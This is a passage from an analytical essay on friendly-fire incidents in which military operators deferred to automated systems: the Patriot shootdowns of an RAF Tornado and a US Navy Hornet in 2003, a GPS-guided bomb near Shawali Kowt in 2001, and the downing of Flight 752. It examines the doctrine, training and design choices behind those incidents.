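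Interference is therefore a well-supported cause, but the exact mechanism remains Postol's inference. The false object would be kilometres away from the aircraft, and Postol's slides do not show how interceptors launched at the false object hit the aircraft.

The soldiers involved knew about the false tracks. Riggs and his crew had joined the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait before the invasion, and they saw nonexistent missiles appear on its screens. At other times the screens showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, as soldiers watched an incoming missile symbol, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports about the problem for higher command, and the battalion's commander demanded answers from Raytheon. The company's trainer on site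 could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion too. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Pilots apparently weren't told either. The father of the Hornet's pilot said his son's only warning was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

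### The Hornet

Hawley writes that Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a further check before any engagement.

Riggs saw no sign that the rules on firing had tightened. He reported that batteries were "weapons free", which he understood to mean that a battalion could launch without higher approval. UPI (2003) defined the term as permission to fire at any target not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", a crew could fire only at an aircraft the system had positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", the crew needed a specific order to fire unless it was defending itself.

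Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another Hornet. The events below happened near Karbala, in central Iraq, apparently within a very short time. The sequence comes from Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

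1. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, known as the Information and Coordination Central.
2. The command post wrongly designated the aircraft's flight path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the fighting, also detected the aircraft and took it for a missile. It concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself and the unit it was defending.
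4. The command post ordered the threatened battery to launch status, and two interceptors left its launchers.

Riggs identifies the threatened battery as Echo Battery, part of the battalion he had accompanied. He had left by then and relied on unnamed sources for the night's events. They told him that Echo's screen showed a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on Echo's position, and several batteries tracking the missile. The soldiers had seen many false tracks, but this one did not resemble them.

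Riggs's sources should be treated with some caution. In the same report, he writes that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, and elsewhere that both aircraft had appeared as ballistic missiles. The RAF board, which had witness statements from both countries, established that the Tornado had been labeled an anti-radiation missile. Riggs's sources may have known more about their own battalion than about another.

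Central Command said that the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But the batteries used the same kind of radar, and if Postol is right, several of those radars tracking the same aircraft created the false track. The matching reports may therefore have had a single cause. The operators' confidence is understandable, because they had been looking for a way to tell real tracks from false ones, and confirmation by another battery must have seemed a sensible test.

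An operator in the threatened crew could also press a tab to display the track's details, including whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's sources said the interceptors launched before anyone could check those data. The data might not have helped anyway because, according to Postol, a false object can move at about the speed of a ballistic missile.

However, some evidence suggests that looking longer would have helped. At Alpha Battery, about 160 kilometres to the south, the screen changed the other Hornet from an unknown target to an enemy ballistic missile. Alpha was farther to the rear and had more time. According to Riggs's sources, its officers were ordered to launch but held off to examine the flight data more closely, and the aircraft survived. Alpha and Echo were in the same battalion and faced similar false labels, but Echo's officers were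 facing what appeared to be a missile seconds from hitting them.

The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire on its own. Its leaders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If the missiles had been real, the same distrust would have been disastrous.

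### Whether anyone ordered the launch

Four accounts describe how the interceptors came to leave Echo's launchers.

| Account | Basis | What the command post ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | Paraphrase of Central Command's summary | The launch of two missiles | The launch |
| NBC News | Quotation from the same summary | The battery to go "to launch status" | Two missiles launched; the summary does not state how |
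| Riggs | Unnamed sources | The battery to bring its launchers up to operate | An automated launch |
| Hawley | His work for the Army on the shootdowns | "Bring your launchers to ready" | An automatic launch by the first available launcher |

The Post's account differs from the other two, but it paraphrases a summary whose wording, as NBC quoted it, fits them. The best reading is that an officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers and that Patriot, in automatic mode, then fired. Riggs and Hawley published this version 13 years apart, but they may have drawn on some of the same people, so their accounts may not be independent.

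The officer's intention is less clear. Hawley writes that the tactical director, who was in charge at the command post, only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Central Command's summary suggests that he meant to fire, because it states that the command post's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". The orders that Alpha Battery reportedly ignored were also orders to launch, although Riggs's sources may have been using the phrase loosely. The accounts could all be roughly right if the director expected to fire within seconds but thought that he had one more order to give first.

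If he meant to fire, he accepted a false label, much as the crew that shot down the Tornado had. If he meant only to prepare, he also misunderstood what his equipment would do. In that case, the standby arrangement would have failed to give people the second look it was meant to provide, because in automatic mode the order to get ready was the last decision anyone made before the launch.

Obedience explains less in this case than in the Tornado's. Central Command found that soldiers had violated procedures for obtaining launch status, though it did not identify the procedures, but it decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry had recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. The board believed he had enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight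 bias.

The timing supports Hawley. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. Navy officials told White's father that White reported seeing two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. To abort them, the director would have had to recognise in that time that a threat reported by two batteries did not exist. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. White's widow sued Raytheon in 2007, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*.

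Whatever the director intended, the loss of the Hornet meets all four tests. The track was false, people at the command post could have kept the launchers on standby, they accepted the track as real, and White died. The command post had more reason for doubt than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because its battalion had been seeing false missiles for weeks, but it also had what looked like much better confirmation.

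### The F-16

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 50 kilometres south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-homing missile in response, which disabled the radar and hurt nobody. The Los Angeles Times dates this to 24 March and FlightGlobal to 25 March. Riggs was at the battery and thought he was under Iraqi mortar fire, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

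Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, an unsupervised battery may have come close to firing on a friendly aircraft, although a radar lock did not necessarily mean that a launch was imminent. A pilot quoted in *Machine Failing* complained that Patriots "were locking us up on a regular basis".

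The F-16's pilot also acted on a machine's warning. A Patriot radar had indeed targeted his aircraft, but he assumed that the radar was Iraqi and fired a radar-homing missile at the battery. The Patriot's classification criteria were designed to account for attacks by such missiles, although this one was American. The incident does not count as a case because nobody died.

### Two in eleven or three in twelve

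*Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, against friendly aircraft. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short article on a television investigation, says Patriots attacked friendly targets three of the 12 times they were used. *Machine Failing* also gives three in 12, or 25 per cent.

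The F-16 accounts for the difference, since nine ballistic missiles, two aircraft shot down and the F-16 make 12. But no Patriot fired at the F-16, so it should not count as an attack on a friendly target. The Defense Science Board's count of three friendly-fire incidents makes sense because the F-16 fired on an American battery. Dividing that three by 12 makes less sense, because a total that includes one radar lock without a launch should include all the others, and nobody has published how many there were.

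Two in 11 is therefore the better figure for how often a US Patriot engagement was a mistake. It counts engagements rather than interceptors. Crews may fire more than one interceptor at a target, as they did at White's aircraft. NBC News cites a White House official's figure of 22 Patriot missiles fired during the war.

The two shootdowns were rare relative to the number of coalition flights. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives a total of more than 41,000 sorties, or about one shootdown for every 20,000. That is the average risk to a flight. For an operator about to launch, the more important figure is that nearly one in five of the targets US crews engaged was friendly.

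Neither figure shows how often crews deferred to false labels. That would require a count of all false missile tracks, including those that nobody fired on. Riggs wrote that there were hundreds. If he is right, crews held fire on nearly all of them, which does not fit the idea that they shot at whatever the computer called a missile. But some of those tracks may have disappeared before anyone could act, pointed at nothing worth defending, or appeared while the launchers were on standby. The share that operators examined and rejected is unknown.

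### Gaps in the public record

The Ministry of Defence's six-page summary covers only the British board and does not state whether the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. Its wording suggests that a person ordered the launch, since the crew "launched the missile" after having about a minute to decide. But Hawley's remark that batteries could "remain" in automatic mode after the loss of the Tornado implies that at least some had already been using it.

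Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings on the Hornet. A spokeswoman told the Post that its commander, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know the outcome. The published summary did not explain why the equipment and several sets of operators had mistaken the aircraft for a much faster missile. The parts quoted in the press also did not mention automatic mode, although Riggs had reported an automated launch ten months earlier.

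On the day the summary came out, the Army announced that Patriot had intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It expressed regret for the three deaths and listed improvements to software and communications, but did not explain what had gone wrong. The Army's own board of inquiry is still known mainly through Hawley's descriptions, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified.

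Even officials with access to secret material lacked some of the data they needed. The Defense Science Board said that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. The Pentagon's testing office wrote in its 2004 review of the programme, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, that it had not yet received enough data to fully evaluate Patriot's performance in combat. Some of the evidence may never have been recorded. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White was working that night. Soldiers had often complained to his team that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

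## How doctrine, training and procurement taught crews to defer

The soldiers who fired on the Tornado and the Hornet were largely doing what the Army had taught them. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that little in his team's assessment for the Army was surprising. Other people had chosen the usual engagement mode, the drills, the length of the training course and the design of the software before a crew sat down at its console, and many of those choices made the crew more likely to accept whatever label appeared on the screen.

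### How automatic engagement became the default

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to stop the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once its operators gave permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. No friendly aircraft fly that high, and a country under nuclear attack can accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot defends lower airspace, where friendly aircraft are common and tracks are harder to classify. In automatic mode, its operators had few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

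The Army's original guidance was that units should not use Patriot's automatic engagement. Some people in the Army wanted to make it the normal way of fighting. Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in January 1984. The studies suggested that automatic engagement was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules were "brittle", meaning that they worked badly in unusual or ambiguous situations.

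This changed with ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Crews in the 1991 Gulf War therefore used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Critics later disputed how well Patriot had performed, but the Army came home, in Hawley's words, "very full of itself". He mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but because nobody died, they barely reduced the Army's confidence. He thinks this confidence turned into complacency and unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

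Hawley recalls arguing against this course in 1992 and writing a paper about it, without success. A warrant officer on the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley did not publish the 1992 version, so readers can't check how specific the warning was, though he and two colleagues published a later version as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). The general problem was on record well before the invasion of Iraq, because an Army research institute had published Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994).

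In May 2002, ten months before the invasion, the Army issued a Patriot manual that made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues. According to a passage they quote from the manual, operators have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. That is true of a real missile, but if the classification is wrong, the crew will still think they have little time, which discourages them from checking the classification.

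The default setting may not explain both shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement. If they are right, the system could not have fired until the operators acted, so their training matters more than the default setting.

### Training by drill

The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) reported in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that the board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

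Drills suit some of a Patriot crew's work, such as setting up the equipment, which follows a fixed sequence of steps that an instructor can test one by one. Deciding what an ambiguous track represents has no fixed sequence, because the next step depends on what the operator has just learned. Hawley and colleagues found that the Army taught both jobs in much the same way, so a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Instructors were also under pressure to certify people for duty, and certification depended on completing the drills.

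The courses were also short. Hawley and colleagues estimated, from conversations with experts, that a new officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's engagements in about eight months. An enlisted operator took about nine, but more than half of the 19-week initial course covered maintenance. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to qualify for the equivalent post, and an American air traffic controller handling flights between airports needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and colleagues cited research suggesting that reaching even the lowest level of expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

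These comparisons show that other organisations thought much longer preparation was necessary, but not that it would have prevented the shootdowns, because Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for Israeli crews. Hawley writes that after 1991 the US Army reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews. That policy is hard to defend, because the Army was also relying more on the machine, and the crews were supposed to notice its mistakes.

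Automation makes that expertise harder to acquire on the job, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Operators of a manual system can start with simple situations and work up to difficult ones. In an automated system, the machine handles the simple situations, so the operator may have to take over for the first time when something has gone wrong. Hawley and colleagues therefore asked whether Patriot operators should first learn on less automated equipment, but had no experiment that answered it.

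### The Defense Science Board's review

The Defense Science Board task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success", but found that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the conditions. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force thought this approach would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but it put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles in Iraq at 4,000 to one.

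If the system had mislabelled just one in 4,500 of the 41,000 sorties as a missile, it would have produced about nine false missiles, as many as there were real ones. The risk was greater than this because the coalition had about 60 batteries, and several of them could observe the same flight. The task force estimated there could have been millions of such observations, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown.

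It recommended a protocol giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. In extracts that Hawley and colleagues quote, the task force called for a "man-in-the-loop" approach and for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

Giving operators more control would not help much if they still lacked the information to use it. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had made sure the problem was permanently fixed. It also found that air-defence systems shared so little data that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

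### What Hawley found

Hawley's research began when Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A team from the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and observing Patriot crews. It reported to Vane that October.

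The team blamed two problems, which Hawley described in Armed Forces Journal. The first was "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated every function they could and left operators to watch the results and override mistakes. The second was "automation misuse" by crews who relied on the system too much. The team was careful not to blame the crews heavily, because it traced their behaviour to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

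The researchers already knew how the incidents had ended when they studied them. The published accounts do not compare the crews that fired with crews that saw false missiles and held fire, so they cannot show how much each cause contributed. Hawley had also warned the Army about automatic mode years earlier and might have been inclined to see his warning confirmed. But his findings fit the laboratory experiments on monitoring and the conclusions of the Army's board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board.

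Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". To reject a false label, an operator has to notice in time that the situation is unusual and know enough about how the system classifies tracks to doubt the label. Operators who can't do this will accept false labels along with true ones, so the result is the same as if the system had fired by itself.

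American rules on such systems require "positive human control", but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined it. In his experience, officials were satisfied if there was a "warm body" at the console. Hawley and colleagues had proposed a stricter definition, under which a decision to fire or hold fire must come from conscious problem-solving rather than simply following the system's recommendation.

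By 2017 Hawley was less sure that training could achieve this. Operators who spend most of their time watching a machine have trouble staying alert, lose touch with the situation and get out of practice. He called reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". This weakens the case, including his own, for training as a complete solution. But he did not want to abandon automation, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling every engagement. He wanted crews to learn through experience when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely.

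### The same technology in the Navy

The Navy's Aegis is a useful comparison because it can do much the same things as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues matched the automated functions of the two systems, then compared how each service used them.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A single mode assigns identities to tracks | Crews can separately turn on rules for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing false returns |
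| A person must order the launch | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |
| Service preference | Automatic engagement by default, under the 2002 manual | Decisions by people |
| Identifying aircraft in practice | Training encouraged operators to trust the system | Several qualified sailors take part and can work manually even when the system is in an automatic mode |

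The two services could therefore give operators very different jobs with similar technology, which supports the view that the Army's reliance on automation was partly a choice. That choice was constrained because Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for a group to discuss a track.

It is much harder to tell which approach was safer. The Navy's emphasis on human judgement did not prevent the crew of an Aegis cruiser from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One or two disasters per service are also too few to compare, especially when the services were fighting different enemies.

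Kahn and colleagues base much of their account of the Navy's approach on a training manual from 1991, three years after the crew shot down the airliner, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained that crew. Some of the Navy's later practice was a response to the disaster. Hawley and colleagues report that Navy researchers concluded, after more than ten years of work, that Aegis operators needed to practise adapting to unfamiliar situations and that crews needed to train as teams. After the 2003 incidents, the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for a similar lack of problem-solving, although the Navy had already done this research.

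### Three explanations

Researchers disagree about whether better organisation could have prevented such accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his theory of *normal accidents* that some systems will inevitably fail because they are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that each event quickly triggers the next and leaves no time to recover. In his view, tight coupling requires central control, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the problem, and an organisation cannot fully provide both.

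The loss of the Hornet fits this theory fairly well, since several radars apparently combined to create the false track, and the standby arrangement interacted badly with automatic mode. But false tracks were not a surprise to the battalion's soldiers, who already knew about them. The loss of the Tornado fits less well, because a descending aircraft met criteria that were too broad, a simple fault that people could have anticipated.

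Operational testing had shown before the Tornado was lost that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operator training, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom the political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes in *Machine Failing*. Ding does not date the test, so it is unclear how long the Army had to act. Even so, the finding is strong evidence that the Tornado's loss did not result from an unforeseeable interaction.

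Supporters of the theory of *high-reliability organisations* are more hopeful. They point to air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where people do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attribute this to habits such as learning from small failures and deferring to whoever knows most about a problem. Hawley says Patriot units lacked these habits, and the handling of the misclassification fault supports him. The Army could have warned crews about the fault without new software. It also failed to pass on what soldiers had learned about false missile tracks to everyone who needed to know.

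Ding objects that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot. The officers at Alpha Battery, who reportedly spared the second Hornet, are a counterexample, but they had more time. Expertise probably helps most when a crew has at least a little time to use it. The theory also risks becoming circular if researchers call an organisation unreliable only after it has had an accident. The short courses and missing warnings are better evidence because investigators could have identified them before an accident.

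Ding's own explanation starts years earlier, with how the military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end, when it is too late for their comments to change much. Ding argues that this causes accidents by producing confusing controls, leaving some dangers undiscovered, and making known dangers expensive to fix.

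Patriot provides evidence for this. Hawley told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Testers also found the misclassification fault, but nobody then fixed it. Ding suggests that if operators had advised designers earlier, the designers might have built classification rules that crews could adapt to the threats in a particular war. Such rules would have addressed the RAF board's complaint about the criteria.

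But late testing does not explain why instructors left the fault out of their courses. Ding also attributes Patriot's IFF problems to the contractor's development process, whereas the Defense Science Board described combat identification as a problem beyond Patriot. Better software development by the contractor would not have fixed the suspected fault in the Tornado's own IFF.

Ding's contrasting example is also only modest evidence about how to make a weapon safer, because it concerns faster updates to a planning tool. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, an Air Force software team that worked closely with users fixed faults in a flight-planning tool within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a mistake would have had different consequences from those in his other cases.

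The explanations overlap, and Hawley draws on all of them. Because the fault was known, poor development and poor organisational learning explain the Tornado's loss more convincingly than inevitability does. Normal accident theory better explains the final steps before the Hornet's loss, when an attempt to add a safeguard changed the meaning of a routine order. None of these explanations requires the operators to have been unusually careless.

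### What the Army changed

After the loss of the Hornet, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, imposed the first major restriction. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles because permission could take too long, but Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

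The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby and, as Hawley explained in Armed Forces Journal, had the same effect without the disadvantages. It addressed the danger that an order to prepare could lead to a launch, but it could not ensure that crews knew enough to decide when to withhold consent.

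Commanders also increased oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, and included incidents like those of 2003 in their exercises. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. However, Hawley and colleagues had warned that simply adding the 2003 incidents to the curriculum could turn them into another drill, in which crews learned to recognise those faults but not to notice new ones.

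Deeper changes to training made less progress. Hawley's team worked with the Army's air-defence school on a demonstration course in which experts coached crews through difficult scenarios. The results were positive, and units gained access to extra training equipment, but the teaching method, which the team considered more important, received little follow-up. Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that personnel rules also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

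A decade after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) found the same weaknesses. Its report for the 2013 fiscal year, *Patriot*, described training as still "inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in two earlier rounds of tests. The Army had made the latest results worse by transferring many experienced operators out of the test unit shortly beforehand. DOT&E was also still asking the Army for exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to check the computer models. These tests would have involved conditions much like those in which a crew had mistaken the Tornado for such a missile.

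In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still not substantially longer and that operators still did not stay in their jobs long enough. Incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

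## Equipment in a state the operator did not know about

The Patriot officer who readied launchers before the Hornet was shot down may not have realised that his batteries were in automatic mode. Such a mistake can kill people even when everything on the screen is accurate.

*Mode confusion* means believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another. Operators can make the same mistake about conditions that aren't modes, such as the direction a radar's computer has stored as north. The operator reads the display correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, because the same reading means different things in different states. Coordinates on a satellite-navigation receiver may be those of a target or of the receiver itself. If a ship's steering control does nothing, it may be broken, or another console may have control of the ship.

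The operator can find the mistake only by checking the state of the equipment, not by studying the reading more closely, and often nothing prompts that check. An accident like this involves deference only if the operator also had evidence that the reading made no sense, or could easily have got some, and relied on the machine anyway.

### The bomb at Shawali Kowt

On 5 December 2001, a US Army Special Forces team was with Hamid Karzai near Shawali Kowt, a village north of Kandahar in Afghanistan. Afghan delegates meeting in Germany were about to name Karzai the country's interim leader. Lieutenant Colonel David Fox, one of the commanders quoted in Frontline's *Friendly Fire*, said that F-18 fighters had aimed lasers at a cave entrance 2.5 to 3 kilometres to the south and dropped two laser-guided bombs, which fell a little short. Air Force controllers on the ground were meanwhile talking to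 the crew of a B-52 bomber about using a 2,000-pound JDAM. At about 9.30 that morning, a bomb exploded on Fox's own position.

The change of weapon mattered because a laser-guided bomb follows a laser that someone has to point at the target, while a JDAM steers itself by satellite to whatever coordinates it is given. The bomb seems to have gone exactly to the coordinates it was given, although Fox described it as having fallen about two kilometres short.

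The usual explanation for the wrong coordinates comes from defence officials who spoke anonymously to the press. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, published in March 2002, they described roughly this sequence:

1. An Air Force controller worked out the enemy's position with the help of a GPS receiver.
2. He changed the receiver's batteries.
3. The receiver came back on and displayed its own location, as it did after every battery change.
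4. He did not re-enter the target's coordinates, and radioed his own position to the B-52.
5. The crew released the bomb.

Accounts differ on how the coordinates reached the bomber. In Time's *The Curse of 'Friendly Fire'*, the receiver transmitted the aim point to the aircraft. In a version discussed in Udell's *The GPS friendly fire incident* (2002), the controller performed "some transformation" on the displayed numbers and then passed them on separately, probably by voice. He would then have had two more chances to notice that the position was his own, once when converting the numbers and once when passing them on. The transformation was presumably a change of format, since adding the distance to the enemy would have sent the bomb somewhere else.

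Even so, he might easily have missed it. In an invented example, a controller's own northing, the figure for how far north he is, is 47310 metres on a military grid. A target two kilometres due south has a northing of 45310 and the same easting, so the two positions differ by a single digit. Converting them to another format could hide even that difference.

The bomb killed three Americans. Master Sergeant Jefferson Davis and Sergeant First Class Daniel Petithory died at once, and Staff Sergeant Brian Cody Prosser died later that day. The Afghan toll is much less certain. Pentagon officials announced five dead that day, according to *Defense Department Report, December 5*, and soon raised the figure to six. The Los Angeles Times interviewed Afghan officials and American military sources and put the number at about 25, which a Central Command spokesman told the newspaper he had no reason to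 challenge. Frontline gives at least 23, and the last figure the Special Forces team's captain, Jason Amerine, had heard was about 27. ARSOF History's *Weapon of Choice*, an account of the US Army's special operations in Afghanistan, gives "at least six". Many bodies could not be identified and nobody kept an official tally of the Afghan dead, but a figure in the twenties is far better supported than six.

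### Training or design

The military was still investigating when the anonymous officials gave their explanation. General Tommy Franks, who led Central Command, told Frontline he suspected that either a ground team had sent a bad location or the aircraft had released the bomb on bad coordinates, but he was not sure which. ARSOF History also bases its account of the battery change on "initial indications". The battery change is a good explanation because it accounts for the bomb landing on the position of the people who requested it. An error in the aircraft could have had the same result only if the crew also had the ground team's position and confused it with the target's.

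None of these accounts reports a formal finding on whether training or design was to blame. ARSOF History calls the receiver's behaviour a "technological quirk" that required the operator to recalibrate after changing batteries. A contributor to the discussion on Udell's site disagreed that it was a quirk, because all the GPS units he had seen displayed their own position first. He thought the problem was "as much one of training as one of design".

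He was right that the behaviour is normal, since someone who switches on a navigation receiver usually wants to know where they are. The behaviour becomes dangerous when the same screen is also used for a target's coordinates, in the same format and without a prominent label. Better training could teach controllers to expect this. The Los Angeles Times notes that the two controllers came from tactical air control parties, whose members had less training than the Air Force's combat controllers.

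But this kind of training depends on someone remembering a rule when they are least likely to. The contributor understood that the controller had very little time, because the aircraft was approaching the target area. Designers could instead have made the receiver keep the target's coordinates through the battery change, or calculate its distance from the target and display a warning if that distance was zero. It would need to be a warning and not a block, because troops about to be overrun occasionally ask for fire on their own position.

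The bombing meets all four criteria for a case. The controller misunderstood the output, he could have checked it against a map or his notes, he apparently did not, and people died. The error was mainly confusion about the equipment's state. The receiver had not recommended anything, and no account suggests that the controller noticed a sign of trouble and dismissed it. He may have trusted the receiver too readily or forgotten what a battery change did, and the evidence does not show which. The B-52's crew also deferred, but to a colleague on the ground rather than to a machine.

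### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had taken off from Tehran minutes earlier. All 176 people on board died. A few hours before, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq in response to the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its forces were expecting retaliation.

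Iran first blamed a technical fault in the aircraft and admitted the shootdown days later. Its Civil Aviation Organisation issued a factual report on 11 July 2020. The report blamed incorrect changes to the air-defence system's alignment and a failure by military personnel to follow procedures, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). The Ukrainian Week's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet blames misaligned air defence system* (2020) reports that the unit had moved that morning and its crew had not recalibrated the system afterwards. The resulting error was 107 degrees. The organisation had earlier identified the weapon as a Tor-M1, a tracked missile vehicle operated by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*.

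A radar on a vehicle measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle. To turn this into a compass direction, the system needs to know which way the vehicle is facing. If the stored value is wrong by an angle *e*, every compass direction on the display is wrong by the same amount:

displayed direction = true direction + *e*

A clockwise error is added to both a target's true bearing and its true heading (subtracting 360 degrees if the result is more than 360). Suppose the error is 90 degrees clockwise, and an aircraft north of the radar is flying west. Its true bearing is 0 degrees and its true heading is 270. The display shows it to the east, at a bearing of 90 degrees, with a heading of 360, so it seems to be flying north.

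Binnie noted that the map in Iran's report gave the airliner's false bearing as 56 degrees, whereas the text gave 52. If the bearing means the direction in which the aircraft seemed to be flying, 56 degrees is roughly north-east. If the 107-degree error was clockwise, the true heading was 56 − 107 + 360 = 309 degrees, or north-west, which makes sense for an airliner leaving Tehran for Kyiv. The airport is south-west of the city, so an aircraft in that area that seemed to be flying north-east would appear to be heading into the capital.

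Misalignment, however, only rotates the picture around the radar. With an error of 107 degrees, an aircraft 10 kilometres away appears about 16 kilometres from its true position, but the display still correctly shows its distance from the radar, its height, speed and rate of climb, and whether it is getting closer to the battery. So even on Iran's account, the crew had some accurate data on a target that was climbing like an airliner after take-off. To establish deference, an investigator would have to find out whether the crew looked at those data and how they interpreted them.

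The crew could also have discovered the misalignment by comparing one scheduled flight with its known route, because the misalignment would have shifted the apparent position of every other aircraft by the same angle.

### What else went wrong that morning

Iran's report attributed the shootdown to the misalignment and to further mistakes in the minutes before the launch. The German broadcaster DW quoted it as stating that the misalignment "initiated a hazard chain". Press summaries of the report differ on the most important later mistake, which involved the crew's superiors. The Ukrainian Week reported that the operators did not seek authorisation to fire, while The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing* reports that they could not communicate with their command centre. If they could not get through, they had lost a check rather than skipped it, much like the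 isolated Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, although they could still have held fire.

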